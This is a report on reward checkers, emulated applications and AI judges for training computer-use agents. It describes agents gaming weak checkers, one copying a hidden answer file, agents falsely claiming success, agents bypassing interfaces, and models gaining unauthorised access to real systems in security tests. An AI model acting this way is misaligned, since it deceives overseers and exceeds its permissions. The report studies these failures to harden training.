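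All-or-nothing scoring is a problem for training, but the inversion is weak evidence of a fault, because the strong model may have got the checklist wrong. Suppose the strong model completes 40 percent of tasks and each weaker one 20 percent. By chance alone, the strong model will fail while both weaker ones succeed on 2.4 percent of tasks (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2). That is two or three tasks in a benchmark of 108, even with perfect checkers.

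Task 018 asks the agent to schedule a meeting using email and a calendar. Shi and colleagues write that an agent can schedule it successfully by a slightly different path, or with a small difference in formatting or timing, and still score zero, the same as an agent that never tried. If so, the checker is rejecting valid solutions. But they don't describe a particular attempt, and timing is a doubtful example, because a calendar entry for 2:15 is a mistake if the participants agreed on 2:00.

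In *OSWorld 2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe audits for both kinds of error. A coding agent writes tests for each task's scoring. Two people complete the task independently, and then several leading agents attempt it, which reveals solutions that the task's author hadn't thought of. In one example of a loophole, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the places along the way, so an agent can get credit for a driving route. They also state that they designed the checkpoints for measurement and not as training rewards, which partly answers the complaint about task 010.

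Some mismatches probably remained after these audits. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in attempts by four models, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 31 to 43 percent of attempts were labelled as having a plausible mismatch between the task's real state and the state that the environment or the scoring recorded. That label also covers expired sessions and environment resets, so the checkers' own error rate must be lower than these figures.

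The day after Scale published its audit, Snorkel AI published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk by project co-lead Mengqi Yuan. It discusses some of the same issues but is not a reply to Scale. Yuan explained that more important or difficult checkpoints carry more weight, which limits dilution. The checker reads only the final state and grades each checkpoint independently, so an agent that gets the beginning wrong and the end right can still earn the later points.

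The benchmark's makers publish corrections only as new numbered releases, so that old scores keep their meaning. Steel notes that the August 8 release changed tasks and grading, but doesn't say whether it changed tasks 010 and 018. That release came out before the audit, and Scale doesn't name the version it examined. The faults may therefore have been fixed before Scale described them, or they may still be there.

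In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of how often checkers reject good work. They took 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures and checked whether each had really failed. Two AI models reviewed all 150. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every one the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
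|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena attempt, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker rejected the answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena's checkers, which read records directly from a business database, made no errors that the reviewers could find.

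The rates for individual benchmarks are rough because each is based on so few trajectories. The 17.5 percent for OSWorld-Verified is compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 29 percent. The overall rate also depends on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 shared cases, which included all the difficult ones, one AI model judged 7.7 percent of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2 percent wrong.

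These percentages are shares of recorded failures, not of true successes, so they aren't false negative rates. Suppose OSWorld's checkers pass 60 of 100 attempts. If 14 percent of the 40 recorded failures were correct, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, the checkers wrongly failed 5.6 attempts. Assuming all 60 passes were correct, the false negative rate is 5.6/65.6, or about 8.5 percent. Dong and colleagues didn't check any passes, so their audit can't support that assumption, and Scale's results are a reason to doubt it.

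Faulty tasks also distort scores more as agents improve. If 5 tasks in 100 are impossible, they make up a tenth of the failures when an agent fails 50 tasks, and more than a third when it fails 14.

### Weak checkers and cheating agents

Shi and colleagues found several ways to score well on office tasks without doing the work. Some checkers look for specific keywords or numbers anywhere in a file, so an agent can get 1.0 by adding figures to the document without labeling them or building a table. Others compare the text with expected phrases that also appear in the instructions, which rewards copying the instructions into the report. Weak file-existence checks gave blank templates and unedited originals more than 80 percent. CUA-Gym would catch this last fault because it requires the start state to score exactly 0.

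If the expected answer in a reference file is wrong, or the comparison treats "Total" and "total" as different words, a correct agent loses points and an agent that takes an odd shortcut may gain them.

In one of Scale's tasks, the agent had to clean a disorganised dataset and present it as a spreadsheet, a report and slides. The score depended mainly on matching a set of expected files, so an agent could do well by reproducing their values without cleaning any data. The checker also scored the same figures in all three files, so a single answer earned credit three times.

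A programmer can find these faults in the checker without running an agent, but finding out whether an agent cheated requires reading its trajectory. In another Scale task, which called for two financial risk reports, the agent used a text-extraction tool to open the file of expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports passed, and a better checker of the finished reports wouldn't have helped, because the copied text was correct. The remedy is to keep the answers off the agent's machine and to search trajectories for attempts to read them.

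How a developer should respond to a suspicious score depends on whether the checker is weak or the agent cheated. If a blank template earns 80 percent, the checker needs fixing, but an agent that submitted one may just have given up. Shi and colleagues advise against treating a weak checker as proof of cheating. An agent that read the answer file should lose its reward even if the checker is sound, because otherwise training will make it look for answer files more often.

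Yuan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 got around the visible interface in 45 of 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 27. Opus mostly did this by changing system settings, but it also forced programs to close and called hidden functions of websites. A user who only wants the result may not mind if a script fills in a form directly, but one who wants the agent to see the form's warnings will. A checker that reads only the final state can't distinguish the script from normal use of the form. Yuan and colleagues therefore report separate safety checks alongside the task score, for problems such as leaked passwords and damaged documents.

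### Would a judge do better?

An AI judge can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as the layout of a slide or the reasoning in a memo, and it doesn't need to anticipate every valid way to do a task. But Scale's judge had faults that would make it a poor replacement for checkers.

Shi and colleagues gave it three identical copies of one output, and it returned 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A checker gave all three the same score. If these had been three attempts in a training group, their advantages would have been about −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, and the agent would have learned from differences that didn't exist. But one example is little evidence of how large the variation usually is, and random errors mostly just slow training down.

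The judge also failed because it couldn't see the whole document. It gave 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. Yet the judge marked the chart items as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them, so the lost points must have come from other items, which Shi and colleagues don't identify. After they added a model that could read the images, the same memo scored 0.98. The improved judge also caught a bar chart in which a leading AI model had drawn a loss as a gain, and gave that memo 0.35.

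Giving credit for charts that the judge can't see is the more dangerous fault in training, because an agent could learn to put its weakest work in those charts.

Scale also reports that its checkers agreed with its judge on 99.5 percent of the items the judge passed. This figure doesn't show whether the checkers catch wrong work, because a checker that passed everything would agree on 100 percent of those items.

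Judges do better on narrow questions. OSWorld 2.0 uses them for 11.5 percent of its total score, mostly to check things like whether an edited image meets a stated requirement, and has them answer yes or no to a fixed checklist. Yuan and colleagues compared four judge models with human labels on 20 tasks. The models agreed with people on 93.0 to 98.5 percent of checkpoints and were more reliable on text than on images.

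### Testing and revising the checkers

Scale's main remedy is corruption testing, which software engineers call mutation testing. The developer takes a correct deliverable, damages it in a way that matters, and runs the checker again. If the score barely changes, the checker needs fixing. The test doesn't require running an agent, so a developer can easily try dozens of corruptions on each checker.

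Corruption testing would also have exposed the fault in the invented email task from CUA-Gym, where an agent could label all 12 messages and still score 1. A developer could take the finished mailbox, add the label to the lunch invitation, and see that the score stays at 1. But someone has to think of that corruption first. Changing one number per document, for example, doesn't show whether the checker would catch deleted rows or a missing warning.

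It also does not address false negatives. To find those, a developer needs the reverse test, which changes a correct deliverable in harmless ways (another date format, a different but equivalent formula) and requires the score to stay the same. Dong and colleagues also recommend testing checkers against valid alternatives and reporting false negative rates.

For the dataset task, Shi and colleagues replaced most of the matching against expected files with recalculation from the agent's own work. Suppose the original data has 1,240 sales records, 60 of them duplicates. The checker adds up the rows in the agent's cleaned spreadsheet and tests whether the report and slides give the same total, so an agent can't pass by copying in a total that its spreadsheet doesn't support. But an agent could still delete half the records and produce three files that agree with one another, so the checker must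 also test that 1,180 records remain and that each matches an original. Scale keeps the expected files as a secondary check, which would help catch missing records.

Unlike corruption testing, which starts from a correct answer, *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from what agents actually do. OpenComputer is a set of 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent writes a library of small programs that read the application's state by the most reliable route available, such as a browser's debugging interface, an office program's scripting interface, a settings database or the saved file. Each task combines about seven checks from the library.

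To find errors in the library, Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and saved the final state of each attempt. A judge used the screenshots to assess every criterion, while the checker graded the saved state. Where the two disagreed, the system determined which was wrong. If it was the checker, a model revised the checker's code or documentation and reran it on the saved state, up to three times. The model could not change the task or the expected outcome.

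Of 450 attempts, 159 produced a disagreement, and the checker was wrong in 76 of those. The revisions fixed 68 of the 76 errors, 47 in the first round. Wei and colleagues also had people grade 120 attempts. The checkers agreed with the human verdict on 85.2 percent of these attempts before the revisions and 94.1 percent afterwards.

The judge alone agreed with people on 95 of the 120, or 79 percent, which is worse than the checkers before any revision. It still helped improve the checkers, because it only had to flag cases worth investigating. Many of its errors came from details too small to notice in a screenshot, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

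The method is weak where Scale's audit found the most trouble. If both the checker and the judge miss a wrong number, they agree and nothing triggers a revision. Most of the saved states were also probably correct, since a strong agent was attempting easy tasks, and correct states mainly reveal checkers that are too strict. Corruption testing looks for checkers that are too lenient, so a developer has good reason to use both methods.

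OpenComputer's reward is the fraction of checks that pass, with no gates. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3 percent of the tasks and had an average reward of 88.4 percent, so its failed attempts earned about 63 percent of the credit on average. If a task has seven equal checks, a fatal error that fails one of them lowers the reward by only 14 percent. OpenComputer also tries to save the agent's work before grading it, which is lenient in the same way as the CUA-Gym checker that presses Ctrl+S. Wei and colleagues offer the tasks for training but used them only to test existing agents, so nobody yet knows how much training with the revised checkers would improve an agent.

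They left out 17 tasks whose results a program couldn't fully check. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes.

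## Echoverse: how faithful a copy of an application must be

A reliable checker only helps if the agent can attempt a task repeatedly from the same starting point. Email, online banking and health records don't allow this. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: every attempt writes to a real account, nothing resets between attempts, and the true state stays hidden behind the screen. If an agent practises paying a bill from a real bank account, the first success leaves nothing for later attempts to pay. The bank also won't let a trainer query its database, so the reward has to come from a judge that looks at screenshots.

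Training on public websites causes further problems. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that a half-trained agent may delete data or buy $5,000 items, and that a site redesign can turn a correct trajectory into a misleading example. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that copies real websites, bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test that runs on live sites. Changes to the sites had made 22 percent of the tasks in an older test, WebVoyager, out of date.

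Developers therefore practise on copies. Nobody can rebuild all of Gmail or a bank, so they have to decide which parts matter.

### How Microsoft builds and repairs its copies

Echoverse, from Microsoft Research, has twelve emulators. Ten imitate types of application, including email, team chat, banking, health-care billing, code hosting and holiday rentals. The other two are for practising date pickers and search filters, respectively.

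Pandya and colleagues call a copy deep if an agent can use its interface to carry out every workflow the tasks require, and if each workflow changes the database precisely enough to be checked. Features that no task needs don't count. A lodging site where the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow, no matter how many pages it has.

To build a copy, people first write a few workflow scenarios, and AI agents expand them into a specification and a list of testable claims, such as "cancelling a meeting removes it from both people's calendars." Builder agents then write the database, the server code and the interface. Verifier agents test each claim by using the interface and reading the database, and fixer agents repair whatever fails. A copy moves to the next stage when at least 95 percent of its claims pass and no remaining fault blocks its use.

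Agents then write goals about records that exist in the database and query it to get the correct results. A verifier agent checks that each goal is possible. It can read the application's source code, which lets it distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. CUA-Gym dropped every task that its trial agent never solved, but Echoverse can keep such tasks if the verifier shows that the interface supports them.

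Each attempt runs on its own copy of the database. When the agent stops, a program lists every difference between the database before and after the attempt, and an AI model compares the list with the required change. The model doesn't see the screenshots or the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't earn a reward just by claiming success.

The grading instructions, however, have the model accept extra changes as long as the required one is present, so an agent that pays the right bill and also a wrong one would probably pass. They also define scores for making all the required changes or none of them, but not for making two out of three. Stricter instructions could easily fix both problems, because the list of differences already includes the unwanted payment.

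### Depth

Pandya and colleagues attribute their gains to the depth of the copies, practice aimed at what the agent gets wrong, and repairs to the copies during training.

To test depth, Echoverse built shallow and deep practice environments for two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI model library Hugging Face. It trained one model on each kind and tested both models on the real sites.

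| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The Hugging Face test has 37 tasks, so the deep model's 17-point gain is about six tasks. The deep model also ran out of steps on 9 tasks instead of 15. If the Allrecipes test is of similar size, the fall after shallow training is only about two tasks. Pandya and colleagues interpret that fall as evidence that training on a shallow copy can be worse than no training, but a two-task difference could easily be chance.

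The experiment also changed the tasks along with the copies. The shallow practice used short, self-contained tasks, while the deep practice used tasks in which early actions affected later ones. The longer tasks may have produced the gain, and a simpler application might have supported them too. An experiment on fidelity alone would train one agent in a rough copy and another in a careful copy, using the same tasks.

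### Practice on a single control

Some failures come from one control that an agent can't operate. For example, an agent may find the right hotel and then get stuck on an unfamiliar calendar. Building another hotel site would give it only one more calendar to practise on, so Echoverse has a date-picker emulator with 100 different interfaces and a filter emulator with 200. The harder date-picker tasks also require some reasoning, such as selecting the last Thursday of January 2026.

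Pandya and colleagues trained separate models on date pickers, on filters and on both, then tested them on types of control that none had seen in training:

| Test | No drill | Date pickers | Filters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen date pickers | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Unseen filter panels | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

The models clearly learned more than a few fixed layouts. Practising on filters improved the date-picker score by 16.7 points, almost as much as the 20 points from practising on date pickers, so most of the gain must come from something the two drills share, such as reading a small panel carefully or checking a selection before submitting it. This weakens the case for diagnosing exactly which control an agent fails on, but it helps anyone who can build only one drill.

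### Repairing the copy before blaming the agent

An attempt can fail because of the agent, the application, the task or the grader. Echoverse sends failed attempts back to the verifier agents, which check the application, task and grader for faults, and training uses what remains. Fixers may not make a task easier just to raise the pass rate.

In the lodging application, agents couldn't reliably operate the guest-count control, so it kept its default value and bookings for larger parties came out wrong. People testing the site by hand could miss this because the control worked for them. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48 to 78 percent. In the forum application, interface repairs and faster page loading raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36. In the chat application, the grader no longer matched the application's data,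 and correcting the grader raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34 to 99 percent.

Without these repairs, training would have punished agents for correct work. It is less clear how much the repairs improved the trained model. A model trained on the first version of the lodging application scored 16.2 percent, and one trained on the repaired version scored 38.5 percent. But each model was tested on the version it was trained on, so the second may have scored higher partly because its test worked properly. Pandya and colleagues argue they can't separate the effects of the repairs, since a repaired application allows tasks that didn't exist before. They could have run the first model on the second version's tasks, which would show how much of the 22-point difference came from better training.

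### From copies to live websites

For the main experiment, GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks in all twelve emulators, and a model with 9 billion parameters learned to imitate the 21,009 trajectories that passed grading. Its average score on fourteen sets of test tasks in the emulators rose from 36.5 to 67.1 percent, compared with 80.7 for GPT-5.4. On live websites it improved much less:

| Test | Connection | Before | After |
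|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Ordinary data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| WebVoyager | Service that avoids bot blocks | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Ordinary data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Service that avoids bot blocks | 40.5% | 43.4% |

All four scores rose, but avoiding the blocks raised the untrained model's scores by 11 to 16 points, more than training did in any row. The last gain, 2.9 points, is within the sampling error of a 300-task test.

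One reason for the small gains is that these tests mostly involve looking up public information, while Echoverse trains agents to change records behind a login. Practice seems to transfer better to tasks that resemble it. Adding the code-hosting application to an earlier training mix raised the score on GitHub tasks from 58.5 to 63.4 percent, although those percentages are consistent with a gain of only two tasks out of 41. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) also reports the largest transfer on outside tests whose structure resembles the practice tasks. The most relevant test would use a real bank or mailbox, but testing there is impractical for the same reasons as training there.

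More trajectories from the same copies stopped helping on live sites. Increasing the number from 6,400 to 20,000 raised the WebVoyager score from 54.8 to 55.6 percent and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 40.1 to 37.2 percent. Adding applications continued to help. In CUA-Gym's experiment, doubling the data helped more than adding applications, but that experiment stopped at 6,000 trajectories. The two results are compatible if a model needs only a few thousand trajectories to learn most of what it can from a set of copies about using other software.

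Pandya and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on five of the applications, starting from the model that had imitated GPT-5.4. Each action earned one point if the database showed that the attempt succeeded, and another if a judge considered the action productive. In a successful attempt, a productive action therefore earned two points and a wasted click earned one. This addresses a weakness of the basic method, which encourages every action in a successful attempt equally. To stop agents from collecting points for quitting at a plausible moment, the last action earned no productivity point if the outcome was wrong.

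The score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8 to 68.0 percent. This was again measured inside the copies, and it comes from a single run. Pandya and colleagues don't report how the model did on live sites afterwards.

### WildAWM: a computer with a history

Echoverse copies applications one at a time, but office work often moves between a website, a chat thread and a folder of files. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, which builds a whole personal computer. (This Wang is not the one who led CUA-Gym.) A coding agent invents a person with a job, contacts and ongoing activities. It then fills the computer one simulated day at a time, so that each day's messages and files follow from the previous day's. By the last day, the average computer holds about 50 local files and 172,000 database records. Fifteen of WildAWM's websites come from WebHarbor.

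In one task, a technician needs surge protectors for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent has to find the owner's approval in an old chat thread and write a script that compares an inventory, a parts list and a product sheet. It then puts the best product in a shopping cart, writes a note and messages a colleague. Two products have the same listed specifications, and only the photographs show which one has the white case the technician wants.

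Before accepting a task, WildAWM has several open-weight models attempt it six times, three times with a hint. At least one attempt must succeed, and the checker must agree with two AI judges on all six. WildAWM then tells one of the judges that its verdict was wrong, and the judge must reach the same verdict after re-examining the evidence. The checker must also reject the untouched starting state. Tasks that models always solve without a hint go back for revision.

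This process produced only 341 tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues had a 35-billion-parameter model imitate a stronger model on 100 of them, then used 208 for reinforcement learning. The trained model improved on all eight outside tests, and its average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4 percent. Its score rose from 69.6 to 80.8 percent on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, and from 33.2 to 49.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified. A 4-billion-parameter model also improved on every test.

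WildAWM's training transferred more broadly than Echoverse's, with far fewer tasks, but part of the gain probably came from learning to use OpenCode rather than from skill with real software. The model works through OpenCode, a coding tool with screen controls attached, and can use the command line. It performed poorly in this setup before training. An earlier Qwen model of the same size, using ordinary screen control, scored 54.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified before CUA-Gym trained it, which is higher than WildAWM's model scored after training, though the two projects may have used somewhat different sets of OSWorld tasks.

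The quality checks seem to matter. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate trajectories on the resulting tasks, its average score across four tests fell by 2.6 to 9.3 points. One of those tests uses WildAWM's own tasks, and on the other three the losses were about 1.6 to 6.5 points.

### Training in the copy and in the real application

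Neither project trained a comparison model in the original software. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) did, using WeChat mini-apps, which are small applications that run inside the Chinese messaging service. It makes a separate small web application for each task, with only the parts that task needs. An agent first attempts the task in the real mini-app. A coding model then writes the copy from the screenshots and actions, adding some wrong options so that the right one isn't obvious. Even a failed attempt is useful, because it shows how the pages look and connect. The model also writes a checker inside the copy and a test script that performs the task correctly.

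About 83 percent of the copies passed their own tests within five tries. Cao and colleagues also kept the last version of each copy that didn't, so agents did some of their practice in copies with known faults.

Echoverse trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in three ways and tested each version on 149 new tasks. People graded the attempts in the real mini-apps, and checkers graded the attempts in copies of the same tasks.

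| Training | Solved in copies | Solved in real mini-apps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58 | 55 |
| Real mini-apps, AI judge | 66 | 61 |
| Copies, AI judge | 71 | 62 |
| Copies, checkers | 73 | 63 |

Cao and colleagues report that training in copies beat training in the real mini-apps by 3.27 percent, or two tasks. Each count of completed tasks has a sampling error of about six, so the experiment can't show which is better. It does suggest the copies were good enough to make practice about as useful as in the real mini-apps, at least for tasks that take five or six screens.

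Some of the improvement from training in the copies did not transfer to the real mini-apps. Training in the copies with checkers added 15 successes in the copies but only 8 in the real mini-apps. Training in the real mini-apps added 8 successes in the copies and 6 in the real mini-apps. A developer who measures progress only in the copies would therefore overestimate it.

Cost is the stronger argument for copying. A real mini-app took 4.81 seconds to respond to an action, and the copy took 0.42 seconds. Whole attempts sped up less, from 13.6 minutes to 6.1, because both times include the model's thinking. At $0.17 a minute for a rented cloud phone, 12,000 attempts in the real mini-apps cost about $28,000 in rent, plus $60 for the AI judge. At that rate, the two million attempts in a CUA-Gym run would cost more than $4.5 million.

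### What copies leave out

GUI-Genesis's copies have no network or outside services. A coding agent that works from screenshots, as in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), can't see delays or rare errors either. Amazon AGI Lab describes the general danger: an agent that practises among fake buttons learns a "happy path" and fails when a real site behaves differently. Particular omissions could teach particular bad habits:

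| Left out | What an agent may wrongly learn |
|---|---|
| Logins | Applications are always open and signed in, so a login page in the middle of a task leaves it stuck |
| Delays | A click with no immediate effect has failed, so it clicks again and places a second order |
| Rate limits | Reloading a page or searching dozens of times costs nothing, which can get a real account blocked |
| Other people | A document is still as it was ten minutes ago, so it overwrites a colleague's changes |
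| Rare server errors | Pressing "Pay" always completes the payment, so it reports success without checking |

These predictions are based on how training works. None of these projects has tested them by removing or restoring one feature at a time to see which omissions do the most harm.

Some copies include a few of these things. About 32 percent of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks require a login, and *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its practice sites. If such problems occur at random, an attempt may fail only because it hit an error that the other seven in its group didn't. A developer can avoid this by scripting the problems. For example, the first payment request can fail in all eight attempts, with the agent rewarded for checking and trying again.

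Some services are too large or changeable to rebuild in code. For search engines, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses its learned world model instead.

### What a copy costs

For Epoch AI, a research organisation, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build practice environments. They cite the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Several interviewees agreed that each task costs $200 to $2,000. An exclusive deal, in which the seller can't offer the same work to other labs, costs four or five times as much.

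A copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks often cost more than the software. At $1,000 each, 300 tasks cost as much as the copy of Slack and 15 times as much as the simple website.

CUA-Gym's items cost about $0.43 each and GUI-Genesis's copies about $0.27, so automatic generation is hundreds of times cheaper than even a $200 task. But labs have a reason to pay more. One researcher complained in an interview that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that people let an AI model write the site and barely check it. WebHarbor found similar problems in a pilot with 26 sites, where 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. People then reviewed each site in two or three rounds of one to two hours, which comes to roughly 300 to 900 hours for all 153 sites.

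Cheap tasks can also end up costing more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a startup in this business, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If a lab saves $1,000 on a task but the checker is wrong, it can waste more on computing than it saved.

Interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of revision. They also wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Such hard tasks need large groups of attempts. At a 3 percent success rate, 86 percent of groups of 64 contain a success, compared with 22 percent of groups of eight. Once the model solves a task about 70 percent of the time, a lab may replace it with a harder one.

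### When a simulation turns out to be real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents show that telling a model it is in a simulation doesn't make its actions harmless, and that developers have to isolate an emulator from real systems and check that the isolation works. They don't show that practising in emulators teaches models to treat real systems as fake, because they happened during tests rather than training, and Anthropic found no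 single cause in its training. In later simulated tests, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Those tests don't establish whether the models would have held back in a real system, and a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation could still do damage.

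## The Universal Verifier: judging recordings of work on live websites

Developers can't copy every website, so agents still practice partly on live ones, where checkers can't access the database. Instead, an AI judge has to use a recording of the screenshots, the agent's actions and its final answer to decide whether the agent did the task.

Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that hosts web browsers for agents, built a judge of this kind called the Universal Verifier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and reports how it performed on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labeled recordings.

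### Earlier judges

The judge from *WebVoyager* (2024) gives an AI model the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, and asks whether the agent completed the task. A long attempt overloads the model with images, and a false claim in the final answer can mislead it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) addressed both problems with a judge called WebJudge. It lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and judges the attempt from the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It ignores the final answer. Across six agents on live websites, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7 percent of attempts, compared with 78.7 percent for the WebVoyager judge using the same model.

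An agreement rate doesn't show how many of the passed attempts were failures. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts by four agents and tested 12 judges on them. Of the attempts that the most precise judge passed, 69.8 percent were real successes. The figure for the tests' official checkers was higher, at 83.8 percent, but they passed only 55.9 percent of the real successes.

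The judges' mistakes often came from believing the agent. In one attempt, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. In another, the agent was asked to buy a box of cereal. It put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge's explanation described a completed purchase.

### Writing criteria from the task alone

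The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) from the task's wording, before it receives any part of the recording. An early version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and tended to choose criteria that the agent had happened to satisfy. For a similar reason, CUA-Gym doesn't show its checker writer the builder's scripts.

Early rubrics also included requirements that were not in the task. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, so a good attempt earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. The improved rubric left those criteria out, and the same attempt passed with 5 out of 6.

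An early mistake also shouldn't lower the score on every later criterion. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but kept the points for reporting the net worth of the person it had chosen. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the judge's improvement during development.

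Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. One question asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight. The rubric gave 9 points for searching and checking availability and 4 for reporting the price, and the agent earned 10 of the 13. If no direct flight had existed, the price criterion would not have counted, and the agent could have earned full marks with 9 points.

### Checking the agent's claims against the screenshots

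Once it has a rubric, the judge goes through the recording in this order:

1. It scores the criteria using only the agent's actions and written claims.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and writes down what they show.
4. It settles which conditional criteria apply and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be wrong.
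5. It scores the rubric again with the evidence from the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
6. It looks for side effects that nobody requested.
7. It decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and then labels each error and the step where it happened.

Comparing the two rounds of scoring helps expose false claims. In one attempt, the agent reported that a captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, but the screenshot of the research paper showed 2.8 percent. A person could easily miss the error, because the agent had opened the right page and the answer looked reasonable.

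The second step produces a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two criteria, while screenshot 13 scored 10 for progress toward checkout. The Universal Verifier keeps several screenshots for each criterion, whereas WebJudge ranks them for the task as a whole, so it can drop the only one relevant to a particular criterion.

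The Universal Verifier needed 65 calls to an AI model to judge a recording with 47 screenshots and three criteria, though most of the calls could run at the same time. At that rate, judging the two million attempts of a CUA-Gym training run would take about 130 million calls.

### Two rewards for one attempt

The judge returns a process reward, which scores how well the agent carried out the steps, and an outcome reward, which scores the result. The process reward counts only the criteria that apply:

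process reward = points earned / points available

The outcome reward is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. When Rosset and colleagues need a yes-or-no verdict on the process, they count a process score of 0.8 or higher as a success.

In the face-wash task, identifying the product might be worth 4 points, finding it on Amazon 3, and taking it to checkout 3 (these values are invented). The agent should stop before paying because the user hasn't approved a payment, and the judge counts a correct stop there as success.

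| What happens | Points | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the product to checkout and asks for approval | 4 + 3 + 3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| The product is out of stock, and the agent reports this | 4 + 3 + 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The product is out of stock, and the agent puts another brand in the cart without saying so | 4 + 3 + 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent did everything it could, but the user still has no face wash. The process reward penalizes the agent for picking the wrong product or giving up after one try, but not for obstacles outside its control, such as missing stock, closed businesses and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots).

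Training with the outcome reward can discourage good actions when an attempt fails through bad luck. Suppose eight attempts at a task are equally good, but a CAPTCHA blocks two of them. With the outcome reward, the six that finish get an advantage of +0.58 and the two blocked ones get −1.73. With the process reward, all eight score the same, so their advantages are zero and the model doesn't change.

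But the process reward is harder to get right, because the judge has to decide whether an obstacle was real and whether the agent tried hard enough. People find this harder too. Two annotators agreed on the process verdict for 73 percent of attempts and on the outcome verdict for 80 percent. An agent might also learn to report obstacles too readily, since a convincing report earns full process credit with less work.

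*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the process reward to select examples for imitation. GPT-5.4 attempted tasks on live websites, and smaller models learned from the attempts that scored at least 0.8. These attempts also had to pass separate judges, which checked whether the agent worked efficiently and whether it asked the user before irreversible steps.

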